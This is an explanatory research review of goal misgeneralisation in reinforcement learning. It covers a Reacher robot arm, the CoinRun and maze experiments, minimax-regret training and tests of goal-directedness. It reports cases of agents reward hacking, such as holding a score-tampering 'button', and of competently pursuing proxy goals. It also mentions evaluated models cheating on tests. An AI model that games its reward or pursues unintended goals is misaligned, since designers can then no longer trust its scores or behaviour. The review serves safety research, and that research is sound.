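# Goal misgeneralisation in continuous control and image-based tasks, and the difficulty of testing for it

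## What goal misgeneralisation is, and what continuous control and image observation mean

Goal misgeneralisation is a failure in which a trained AI system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them towards a goal its designers did not intend. Researchers have studied it mostly in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score. For example, suppose designers want a simulated robot arm with two joints to bring its hand to a target. Throughout training, the target sits 15 centimetres to the left of the arm's base, and the arm becomes very good at reaching it. If someone then moves the target to 15 centimetres to the right of the base, the arm still reaches smoothly to the left.

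The designers' score was correct, since it rewarded closeness to the target wherever the target was. But during training, "go to the target" and "go to the spot on the left" called for the same movements, so both earned the same score. The arm is a thought experiment, but *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reports the same pattern in a video game. The agent ran past a coin to the end of the level, where the coin had always been during training.

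### The arm, its reward and its training

The program that controls the arm is the agent. Its policy is the rule, here a neural network, that turns what the agent currently observes into an action. After each action the agent receives a reward, a single number. An episode is one attempt from a fresh start to a fixed end, and its return is the sum of its rewards. (Most algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t for some γ below 1.) Over the many episodes of a training run, the algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. Chance affects every run, so researchers repeat it from several random starting points, or seeds, and average the results. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations the agent meets in training and those it meets afterwards, such as a target that has been moved to the right.

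The arm itself is a standard task, Reacher, which comes ready-made in Gymnasium, a library of test tasks for reinforcement learning. According to the documentation page, Gymnasium's *Reacher*, the agent acts by setting two torques, one at each hinge, and each torque can be any real number between −1 and 1. An episode lasts 50 steps of 0.02 seconds, or one second of simulated time. The target normally appears at a random position, and the left-only training described above departs from the standard task in that respect alone. At every step the reward is

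r = −‖h − g‖ − 0.1 × (a₁² + a₂²)

where h is the position of the hand and g that of the target, both in metres, and a₁ and a₂ are the two torques. In words: minus the distance from hand to target, minus a small penalty on effort. The reward can never rise above zero. Both torques at full strength cost 0.2 per step, as much as a hand 20 centimetres off target, so the best return goes to an arm that moves over economically and then holds still.

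Reacher is a continuous control task because its actions are real numbers, whereas a video game offers a short list of buttons. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018), which presents a widely used collection of such tasks, describes physical tasks as continuous in state and time too. A body's state consists of positions and velocities, which change according to the equations of motion. The arm therefore has no single "go left" action. Moving left takes a long series of small, well-timed torques, and an agent that does it smoothly has learned a good deal about how the arm moves. The Control Suite has its own version of Reacher with a different reward, which is 1 when the hand is inside the target and gives no credit for a near miss, so scores on the two versions are not comparable.

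Both versions run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that computes how jointed bodies move and what happens when they touch things. The name stands for "Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact", according to MuJoCo's *Overview*. The company Roboti first developed the simulator. Google DeepMind bought MuJoCo in October 2021, made it free, and published the source code in May 2022.

### Numbers or pixels

How the agent acts and what it observes are separate choices. In the state version of Reacher, the agent observes ten numbers: the cosine and sine of each joint angle, the target's two coordinates, each joint's angular velocity, and the horizontal and vertical offset between hand and target. The agent completes the task by bringing the last two numbers to zero.

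Under left-only training, even so plain a hint does not rule out the wrong goal. The target's coordinates never change, so nothing in training pushes the network to use them. The offset does change, but the joint angles alone determine it because the target is fixed. A network that uses only the angles and velocities can therefore score as well as one that uses the offset. It would take an experiment to find out which of the two a real training run would produce, and the result would depend on the network and the algorithm.

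In the pixel version, the agent receives images instead of a list of positions. *V-Simba* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a neural network design for control from images, uses a typical set-up. Its input is the last three colour frames, each 84 by 84 pixels, which comes to 63,504 numbers instead of ten. A single frame shows where the arm is but not how fast it is moving, while three frames give some evidence of both. The images may still leave out part of the true state, so Kim and colleagues treat control from pixels as a problem of partial observation.

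*Using Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Continuous Control of Robotic Arms* (2018) describes training on a near copy of Reacher, where most of the policies receive only screenshots at test time. Working from screenshots is much harder than working from the angles and the target position, because there are far more possible inputs and the algorithm has to find the useful information in the pixels by itself. Kim and colleagues say that agents trained on images learn more slowly than those trained on state, and that their performance drops more when conditions change.

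An image of the arm shows the target's colour, shape, position in the frame and surroundings. If any of these never varied in training, the agent could later pursue that feature instead of the target. Reacher is convenient for studying this because researchers can switch the observations between numbers and images while keeping the body, physics and reward the same. In the Control Suite, the switch takes a couple of lines of code.

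### Three ways for the arm to fail

The reach to the left is goal misgeneralisation. "Go to the spot on the left" is a proxy goal, which *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes as a goal that "induces similar optimal behavior in most situations encountered during training" but very different behaviour in some new ones. The target on the right creates a distinguishing situation, in which the proxy goal and the intended goal require different movements. The arm's "goal" here is only a description of its behaviour. The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) requires neither an internal representation of a goal nor a desire to pursue it, only that the behaviour looks like a good solution to some task other than the intended one.

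Reward hacking needs a flaw in the reward. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, added one to the reward for this same arm. They gave a one-time bonus of 50 for keeping the hand inside a small fixed region for 15 consecutive steps, to represent a button that the robot could hold down to tamper with its own score. The bonus is more than three times the 15 points that the hand loses by staying 30 centimetres from the target for a whole episode. An ordinary learning algorithm found the button, typically after an episode in which the target happened to lie in the region. Opryshko and colleagues define reward hacking as a change of policy that raises the return under the reward the agent receives and lowers the return under the reward the designers intended.

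*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into cases where the scoring rule itself is wrong and cases where the rule is reasonable but a glitch or omission in the environment lets the agent bypass the challenge. It acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy, and the button example could fit either category.

In a capability failure, the arm stops working well. For example, turning the camera upside down in the pixel version may make the arm flail or jam against the end of its range. Shah and colleagues produced nearly the same contrast between capability failure and goal misgeneralisation with one agent in a simulated 3D world. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow an expert partner that knew the order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. The agent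 showed goal misgeneralisation when they left the view alone and replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order. It skilfully followed this partner around the obstacles and kept collecting penalties, even though it could observe them.

The second was also worse, since an agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have ended with a reward of 0 or 1. With the arm, too, an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal can score lower than one with no skill. If the target is 15 centimetres to the right, a hand resting on the left-hand spot is 30 centimetres away and loses about 15 points over an episode, leaving effort aside. A hand that stayed at the arm's base would lose about 7.5.

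### Telling the failures apart

Langosco and colleagues point out in a footnote that the score on the training reward distinguishes reward hacking from goal misgeneralisation. A reward-hacking arm that holds the button scores high. A misgeneralising arm that reaches left scores low, because the reward is correct and the arm is not doing what it rewards. But a flailing arm also scores low, so the score cannot distinguish goal misgeneralisation from a capability failure. To tell those two apart, someone has to watch the movement or recompute the return under a suspected proxy. If the proxy is closeness to the spot on the left, the misgeneralising arm scores almost perfectly and the flailing arm does not.

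*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes that Langosco and colleagues define goal-directed behaviour formally but never say what counts as a low reward. This matters little in Reacher, where an arm that performs well scores near zero and the misgeneralising one near −15, but it matters more when an agent gets part of the way to both goals.

A video of the arm is not enough to diagnose goal misgeneralisation without the reward function that trained it. Suppose the designers had taken a short cut and rewarded closeness to the left-hand spot, since the target was always there. The arm would make the same reach to the left once the target moved, but it would score high on the reward it was given, so the fault would lie with the reward. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a badly specified reward can produce failures that look like goal misgeneralisation.

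An arm that has only ever reached left may not know how to reach right, and definitions differ on whether its failure would then count as goal misgeneralisation. For Langosco and colleagues, goal-directed behaviour with a low reward is sufficient. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be able to carry out the intended task in the new situation, and otherwise class the case as a failure of capability. Their test of ability, which they call provisional, is whether a little further tuning brings out the skill quickly compared with learning it from scratch. For the arm, this would mean training it briefly with targets on the right and comparing its progress with that of a newly initialised arm. Shah's requirement seems better for continuous control, because a change of goal often requires movements that the agent has never practised.

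### Where the names come from

The distinction between losing a skill and using it to pursue the wrong goal is older than the term "goal misgeneralisation". Abdel Sadek and colleagues trace it to Paul Christiano, who in 2018 contrasted "benign" failures of generalisation, where the agent is incompetent, with "malign" ones, where it competently pursues something unintended. Langosco and colleagues say the distinction was perhaps first made explicit in two 2019 works, one by Evan Hubinger and co-authors and one by Vladimir Mikulik. Much of that early discussion concerned mesa-optimisation, in which a trained model itself contains a learned optimisation process, but goal misgeneralisation does not depend on such a process.

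An early public version of the Langosco paper used the phrase "objective robustness failure", which Hubinger had used in 2020. Rohin Shah proposed "goal misgeneralisation", and Langosco and colleagues adopted it to avoid having two terms for one phenomenon and confusion with faulty reward specification. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, still apply the term to an agent that "performs competently but pursues unintended goals" outside its training conditions.

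The term "reward hacking" has been used less consistently. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, gave the first formal definition, in which optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true one. Many people now use the term for any cheating by an AI system. A reader's comment under the LessWrong post *confusion around the term reward hacking* quotes METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, as using it this way while noting that the models receive no reward for their scores on its tests. Such cheating may come from a faulty reward in training or from misgeneralisation after training on a correct one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also blurs the distinction by suggesting that reward tampering, which the arm's button imitates, can count as a kind of goal misgeneralisation. It notes too that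 a faulty reward and a misgeneralised goal can occur together.

The LessWrong post recommends using "reward hacking" only for the exploitation of a misspecified training reward, and the rest of this report uses the phrase in that sense. If the reward was correct but the agent competently pursues something else, the failure is goal misgeneralisation, even if the behaviour looks like cheating.

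## Theory: when training cannot tell two goals apart

According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralisation can occur only if two conditions hold. First, training must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, because an agent that sees too little variety tends to memorise a sequence of actions that fails as soon as anything changes. Second, a proxy goal must correlate with the reward during training but not later. Whatever the agent pursues must have correlated with the reward in training, since the agent earned a high reward there.

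Both conditions are easy to meet, because almost any realistic task needs varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. The left-trained arm meets them if the target stays in the same place but the arm's starting pose varies enough that it has to learn to steer.

The conditions are not sufficient, though. Left-only training is consistent with more than one goal, and which one the arm learns depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its learning algorithm to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the training equally well.

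### Why the proxy often wins

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler or denser than the intended goal. A denser proxy gives feedback more often. They compare this with human evolution, which selected for number of descendants but produced people who care more about food and love. The argument from density is incomplete, because in ordinary training the agent never receives the proxy's reward. Langosco and colleagues suggest density as a reason for one of their results but do not test it separately.

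The evidence for simplicity is better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes where the cheese nearly always lay on a dish. The mouse observed the maze as a stack of grids, one of which marked the cheese. When a single grid marked the dish as well, every training method was fairly robust, even if the cheese and the dish were rarely apart in training. Adding more copies of the dish grid, without changing the reward or the mazes, made ordinary training much more likely to produce a mouse that went for the dish. A camera image may create a similar imbalance whenever one object covers more pixels than another.

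Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, tracked an agent through training on a similar task. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and in a random square in the rest. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability. Next it took a fixed route towards the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could. It went straight to the cheese only in a third phase. At each change of phase, the agent's regret (its shortfall from the best possible return) fell sharply, while the estimated complexity of its policy rose. If training had stopped during the second phase, the agent would have been left with a corner-seeking policy, even though the cheese was usually elsewhere.

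### Deciding whether behaviour is goal-directed

To call a failure goal misgeneralisation, one has to show that the agent is pursuing a goal. Langosco and colleagues use a test from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) that compares two ways of predicting a system. The system can be treated as an "agent" and predicted from what it optimises, or as a "device" and predicted from a rule that links its inputs to its outputs. A falling stone is easier to predict as a device, while a program that plays Go well is easier to predict from the goal of winning than from its long list of weights. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

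The formal version starts from a trajectory τ, the record of what the system observed and did. It then computes two probabilities:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R), summed over candidate rewards R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d), summed over candidate devices d

Here p(τ | R) is the probability that a system pursuing R would produce the trajectory τ, and p(τ | d) is the same probability for a system following the fixed rule d. The weights η are the prior plausibilities of the candidates, and each weighted sum is called a mixture. Under the definition of Langosco and colleagues, a policy shows goal misgeneralisation if its reward in the new situation is low and p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average over its trajectories. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each candidate goal given the trajectory is proportional to p(τ | R) × η(R). Trajectories from training alone cannot distinguish two goals that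 call for the same movements, because the trajectories are equally likely under both.

Orseau and colleagues allow for imperfect agents by assuming that an agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, then averaging over all values of ε between 0 and 1. For example, suppose a walker on a grid takes ten steps, each the only best move towards a certain square. The average of (1 − ε)¹⁰ is 1/11. If 400 squares are equally plausible goals, that square contributes 1/11 × 1/400 = 1/4,400 to the agent mixture. The negative natural logarithm of that is 8.4. A lower number means a better prediction, and a difference of 1 means a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

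Orseau checked the definition for Langosco and colleagues in a 20-by-20 gridworld, using scripted trajectories instead of a trained network. To simulate goal misgeneralisation, the scripted agent took the shortest path to the goal's former position. To simulate capability failure, it moved at random for up to 50 steps, but if it crossed a memorised path, it followed that path.

| Scripted behaviour | Agent mixture, −log p | Device mixture, −log p | Probability of "agent" |
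|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders after the start has moved | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The misgeneralising trajectories are about eight million times more probable under the agent mixture than under the device mixture. The wandering trajectories fit both mixtures badly, but fit the device mixture slightly better. The successful policy in the last row also counts as an agent, so the low reward is needed to identify the policy in the second row as a failure.

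This was an easy test, because the agent model predicts a shortest path. A trained policy that gets partly lost on the way to the wrong place would be harder to classify. The result also depends on which candidate goals are included. In an experiment by Orseau and colleagues, a system that turned whenever it met a wall scored 20.1 as a device and 45.6 as an agent. An onlooker might describe its goal as avoiding walls, but the only candidate goals were four coloured balloons.

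### Why the test does not extend to torques and pixels

Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful prior over goals is hard to define and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. Computing p(τ | R) requires knowing the best behaviour for R, which means solving the whole control problem again for every candidate. In the gridworld, this takes a few hundred small planning problems. For the arm, "hand at this spot" alone gives a continuum of goals, and there are also goals about speed, posture or the colour of the target. Each goal might need its own training run.

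Real-valued actions cause problems even when the goal is known. The formula above counts how often the system chose a best action, but an arm almost never produces the exact best torque. Langosco and colleagues mention a common alternative, in which the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its return. Calculating that probability requires integrating over all possible trajectories. One Reacher episode has 50 steps with two torques each, so the integral has 100 dimensions.

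With image observations, the device mixture also becomes unmanageable. Orseau and colleagues used devices that were tables of 24 rows, one for each combination of the kind of cell ahead and the last move. Even these tables allow about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. A table for the pixel version of Reacher would need a row for every possible set of 63,504 pixel values, and hardly any row would be used twice. Neural networks could replace the tables, but the mixture would then have to sum over all their possible weights.

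*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) roughly approximates the agent mixture by drawing policies uniformly at random, which takes less computation, though it calls the original definition more elegant. In continuous control, a random policy mostly flails, so even a very large sample might contain nothing that resembles a skilled reach. Comparing the arm's returns under a few suspected proxies is more practical, but it misses any proxy that nobody suspected.

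### An average can hide the wrong goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues study which training objectives can leave an agent with the wrong goal. In their analysis, a "level" is one setting of everything that can vary in the environment, such as the target's position. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. It is distinguishing by an amount C if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best return under the intended goal.

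Suppose that 2% of the training levels are distinguishing, and a policy that ignores the intended goal loses 10 points on each of them. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere then loses 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 points on average. Its worst-case regret, the largest gap on any level between the best possible return and its own, is 10 points. Training that gets within 0.2 points of the best average return can therefore produce this policy. If some policy does well on every level, getting within 0.2 points of the lowest possible worst-case regret would rule it out.

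The first theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues generalises the average-return half of this calculation. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, write α for the share of distinguishing levels in training, and allow training to stop within ε of the best average return. If α is no larger than ε, some policy that meets this stopping condition is exactly optimal for the proxy after training. If a share β of the later levels is distinguishing by C, that policy loses more than βC in average return on the later levels. The proof uses the policy that always takes the best action for the proxy. In training, this policy loses no return on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the distinguishing levels, which make up a fraction α of the total.

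Their second theorem concerns minimax regret, a rule Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, which selects the policy whose worst-case regret is smallest. That minimum is zero, because a policy that can see which level it is in could in principle act optimally in all of them. Any policy within ε of the minimum is therefore within ε of the best return on whatever mix of levels it meets later, since the worst case already covers that mix. Conversely, any policy that stays within ε of the best return on every possible mix must be an approximate minimax-regret policy.

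The second proof does not use the proxy. The guarantee covers lost skills as well as wrong goals, which makes it both strong and hard to achieve.

The first theorem shows only that a proxy policy is permitted, and real training may do better. In the video game of Langosco and colleagues, placing the coin at random in 2% of levels already improved matters greatly. The theory of Elliott and colleagues suggests why the share of such levels matters. It describes an idealised learner which, after n episodes, favours the kind of policy with the lowest value of

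n × regret + λ × log n

where λ measures complexity and smaller terms are left out. Suppose for illustration that the policy with the intended goal has no regret but a λ that is 20 higher than the proxy's. In the 2% example, the proxy's average regret is 0.2, and the learner switches to the intended goal after about 650 episodes. If distinguishing levels are a hundred times rarer, the switch takes about 117,000 episodes. If there are none, it never comes. Actual training algorithms differ from this learner, and Elliott and colleagues have compared the two only in a gridworld.

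The minimax-regret guarantee assumes that designers can train the agent in distinguishing levels, although they don't need to know in advance which levels those are or what the proxy is. It also assumes that the reward is correct in these levels, where designers are most likely to have overlooked something. Finally, the theorem assumes a perfect search for the worst case, but this can be relaxed. In the version that treats training as a game between the agent and a level-chooser, a search that falls δ short adds δ to the bound.

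Measuring the worst case in regret rather than return matters because a search for the levels with the lowest return tends to find impossible ones. An impossible level has zero regret, since no policy could do better there. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues searched for low-return levels, about 80% of the stored mazes had cheese that the mouse could not reach, compared with about 18% of the mazes in the usual supply. Agents trained this way did badly even on ordinary levels.

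### The maze experiments

To test the theorems, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used three kinds of maze on a 13-by-13 grid. In the first, the cheese is normally in the top-left corner, and the proxy is to go to that corner. The second is the cheese-and-dish task, with six copies of the dish grid. In the third, the mouse earns reward by opening chests with keys, and the proxy is to collect keys for their own sake. Most of its training levels have three keys and ten chests, while the distinguishing levels have ten keys and three chests.

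The share of distinguishing levels in the training supply ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Each agent trained for 200 million steps, or 400 million in the keys task, and was then scored on 256 levels from the distinguishing generator. The agents observed exact grids, not images.

Ordinary training drew levels at random from this supply, a method called domain randomisation. The researchers compared it with two forms of regret-based environment design, in which a second program, the adversary, looks for levels where the agent's regret is high. One form stores 4,096 levels and replays those with the highest estimated regret. The other, ACCEL, also makes small edits to stored levels. In the main experiments, these edits could move walls but could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. For each form, the researchers tried two ways of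 determining the best possible return on a level, either using the highest return any attempt had achieved there or calculating it exactly with a graph algorithm.

Agents trained with domain randomisation misgeneralised unless distinguishing levels made up at least about 10% of the levels in the corner and keys tasks, or about 1% in the dish task. In the corner task, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods generalised correctly at 1%. ACCEL with exact regret was robust to misgeneralisation in all three tasks at every share of distinguishing levels above zero. It took about 80 minutes per run in the corner and dish tasks, twice as long as domain randomisation.

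Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked two other returns to rule out that the agents had lost skill. The agents still did well on non-distinguishing levels. On distinguishing levels, the proxy return was high where the true return was low, as expected if the mouse was heading for the corner or the dish. The evidence is weaker for the keys task, where the proxy is hard to write as a reward. For that task, the researchers counted the keys the mouse was carrying, since it has no use for more than three keys when there are three chests.

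Longer training helped domain randomisation a little. In the dish task, when 1 level in 1,000 distinguished the two goals, agents trained this way gradually stopped misgeneralising as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. When such levels were rarer, domain randomisation still performed worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

Regret-based replay methods cannot use a kind of level they have never sampled. These methods, and ACCEL with restricted edits, therefore lost their advantage as levels that distinguish the two goals became very rare or disappeared. ACCEL with edits that could move the cheese could prevent misgeneralisation even when the training distribution contained no such levels, but someone had to include cheese position among the things an edit could change.

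The other failure occurred in the keys task, where ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation when it estimated regret from the highest return seen so far. In levels with few chests, the mouse seldom gets a high return by luck, so the highest return seen underestimates the best possible return. These levels then appear to have little regret, and the adversary discards them even though they would have corrected the agent.

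### What carries over to physics tasks

The minimax-regret theorem can still hold with continuous states and actions, since it mainly needs the relevant best and worst values to exist. Image observation is a greater obstacle, because the proof gets zero regret from a policy that can see everything about its level. Suppose the camera sometimes cannot see the arm's target, which is equally likely to be 15 centimetres left or right of the base. The safest choice is to hold the hand in the middle, which loses about 7.5 points over an episode whichever side the target is on. A minimax-regret policy can then lose up to 7.5 points on every other level too. The arm could therefore ignore a clearly visible target and go to its old spot on the left whenever the target is within 15 centimetres of that spot.

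In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024), Beukman, Coward and colleagues showed that this affects training as well as theory. Once the agent reaches the lowest possible worst-case regret, the adversary keeps choosing levels where the agent cannot improve, so learning stalls on the other levels. Their refinement keeps improving the agent on those other levels, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a rule like this could repair their own guarantee under partial observation.

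*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced regret-based environment design and tested it on the MuJoCo hopper, a simulated body that moves by hopping. An adversary added torques to the hopper's joints at every step, and the limit on its strength rose from 10% to 100% of the agent's own over 300 iterations. An adversary that minimised the agent's return made the task impossible once it reached full strength, and the return stayed at zero for the rest of training. A regret-based adversary kept the task solvable, and the hopper trained against it coped better with new masses and amounts of friction.

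Later work has mostly used BipedalWalker, in which a two-legged body crosses rough ground defined by eight parameters, such as stump height and pit frequency. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), which introduced ACCEL, reports close to 75% of optimal performance, almost three times that of the best rival method. *TRACED* (2025) improved the regret estimate and matched or beat a strengthened version of ACCEL on six unfamiliar terrains with half as many training updates. These results show that regret-based training can work with real-valued actions. But the adversary in these experiments changes the forces or the ground and never the goal, so they test the robustness of skills and do not test for goal misgeneralisation.

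The search space for bad levels is also much larger than in a maze. A 13-by-13 grid has at most 169 places for the cheese, whereas eight terrain parameters with ten settings each give 100 million terrains. The hopper's adversary chooses new torques at every step. Assessing one candidate takes whole episodes of simulation. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* attributes its rival methods' poor results partly to the high proportion of terrains from which an agent learns nothing.

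No graph algorithm gives the best possible return on a stretch of rough ground, so regret there has to be estimated. Dennis and colleagues train a second agent and subtract the first agent's return from the second's. If both learn the same proxy, the difference is close to zero and the wrong goal goes unnoticed. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026), which also ran its method on BipedalWalker, uses a stand-in score that measures how far recent returns exceeded the agent's own predictions and counts any shortfall as zero. An arm that always reaches left would soon learn to predict its low return on right-hand targets accurately, so its score there would be near zero while its true regret was about 15 points.

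Reacher avoids most of these difficulties. The target's position has only two coordinates, so a modest grid covers the search. A skilled arm comes fairly close to the maximum return of zero for any target within reach, so when a return is very negative, its size is a good estimate of regret. An adversary that could move the target would quickly find that the left-trained arm does worst on the right. One could therefore test the minimax-regret argument in continuous control on a task like this without first having to estimate regret on rough terrain, which is harder.

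## Experiments in games and mazes seen as images

In theory, an agent can learn the wrong goal, but only experiments can show whether trained agents do. Langosco and colleagues ran the first experiments designed to test this, which they made public in 2021 and published in 2022. They used Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games from OpenAI. A program generates each game's levels, so an agent has to learn to play rather than memorise one route.

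All four experiments used much the same set-up. The network received one image at a time and had no memory. It trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. The researchers then stopped the training, changed one thing about the levels and watched what the agent did. They repeated the experiments with several random seeds and saw the same behaviour.

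### CoinRun

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin, which ends the episode. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents cope with new levels, and placed the coin at the far right of every level. An agent therefore earned the same reward whether it learned to get the coin or to get to the right-hand end. This overlap was an unintended part of the benchmark's design.

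For the test, Langosco's team moved the coin to a random place that the character could reach. The agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

The team then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in 2% of levels was enough to make the agents miss the coin far less often. (One reader of the chart in the first public version estimated the drop at about two-thirds.) In the corner mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, ordinary training needed a share of about 10%, so no single threshold holds across games.

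An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes run into it. To estimate how often, Langosco and colleagues measured how many invisible coins an agent would pick up by accident. Even agents that had never encountered a misplaced coin in training missed the visible coin less often than this baseline, so the sight of the coin seems to have attracted them slightly.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten seeds, a different learning algorithm and a network with memory. Their agents earned almost the same reward whether or not the misplaced coin was visible, which suggests that they hit it only by chance. The two teams agree on the main result but differ on whether the coin influenced the agents.

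Shah's team also tried a different fix, spreading the coin evenly over the last 20% of the level in training, in steps of a tenth of the level's length, so that it lay short of the end in about two levels out of three. Agents trained this way collected coins anywhere in the level, including far to the left of any they had seen in training. The training levels only had to separate the coin from the end of the level often enough, without covering every position.

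Both fixes need a correct reward in levels where the coin has moved. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, describes an attempt to do without that reward, using an agent called ACE. ACE trained in ordinary levels and then kept learning in the altered levels without any reward there. The paper reports that ACE generalised to the coin. But unlike the agents in the original experiment, ACE had experience of the altered levels before its test, so the two results are not directly comparable.

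### Cheese in the corner

The Maze I experiment replaces the coin with a piece of cheese and the character with a mouse. During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner of the maze. When Langosco and colleagues put it somewhere else, the mouse found its way through unfamiliar mazes to the upper right corner and ignored the cheese.

They also trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, varying the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but the improvement was slow, and the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Langosco's team found this somewhat surprising, because with even a modest region the exact corner is usually the wrong place to go. A likely reason is that heading for the upper right still brings the mouse close to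 the cheese in every training maze, so only the last few steps depend on where the cheese is.

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used the language model GPT-4 Turbo to correct the mouse agent. They trained the agent for 50 million steps, then gave the model a description of the task and a sample of the agent's routes. In 80% of queries, its response noted that the cheese could not be told apart from its location. The researchers then ran the agent in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere and had the model choose the better route in each of about 1,800 pairs. They trained a reward function on these choices and used it in place of the original reward for the last 25 million steps, with the agent back in its usual training mazes.

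This raised the reward in unfamiliar mazes for seven of the region sizes, most of all for size 4. The method can strengthen a weak signal in the training mazes but not create one, so it did not help when the cheese always lay in the exact corner. In those mazes, a mouse that seeks the cheese and a mouse that seeks the corner take the same path and would earn the same reward under any reward function.

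### Colour against shape

In CoinRun and Maze I, the proxy was a place or a direction, whereas Maze II tests two visual features against each other. The mouse learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in the maze. In the test, Langosco and colleagues gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out those in which it could reach the gem only by passing through the line.

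The training reward does not determine which choice is correct, because it never covered red lines or yellow gems. The result is a case of goal misgeneralisation only if the designers wanted lines. Either way, it seems to show that agents generalise more readily by colour than by shape, and a follow-up study set out to check this.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, first found a flaw in the original test. The game draws its pictures at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks them to 64 by 64 for the agent. In the largest mazes, each square is then two or three pixels wide. The line vanished in about half of the levels they sampled, and the gem in about a fifth. If an agent goes to the gem because it cannot see the line, its choice does not show a preference for colour.

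They therefore built a simpler version, with small mazes, no dead ends, and lines and gems in pure colours that stayed visible. Training took 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes. In most experiments they trained 100 agents that differed only in their seed and tested each on 1,000 levels. As with the invisible coins, they also measured how often agents reached an object by accident. An agent heading for one object stepped on a second, invisible one about 20% of the time, so choosing an object in 80% of episodes counts as a full preference for it.

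Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most agents preferred the gem, as in the original experiment, though several had no preference. But when Ramanauskas and Şimşek made the line green, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. All the agents had learned the same task by the same procedure, and most remained competent.

The way a computer stores colour largely explains this. The network receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in the red and green grids and dark in the blue one. An agent can learn to find a yellow line through either bright grid, and which one it uses depends on chance. If it uses the red grid, a green line isn't bright there, so the agent goes to the yellow gem. If it uses the green grid, the line and the gem are both bright, and the line's familiar shape may then lead the agent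 to choose it. The two agents differ only in which grid they rely on, but an observer would conclude that one follows colour and the other shape.

To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek compared two choices by the same agents on black backgrounds. Agents with a stronger preference for a green line over a red one also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, as the explanation predicts. The relationship accounted for 56% of the variation. One result goes against the explanation. Agents trained on a red line should have had only one useful grid, so the researchers expected them all to generalise alike, but the agents split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they do not know why.

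They also looked for rare behaviour among 512 agents trained to reach a white line. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. An experiment with ten seeds, a large number for this field, would have had about a 2% chance of including such an agent.

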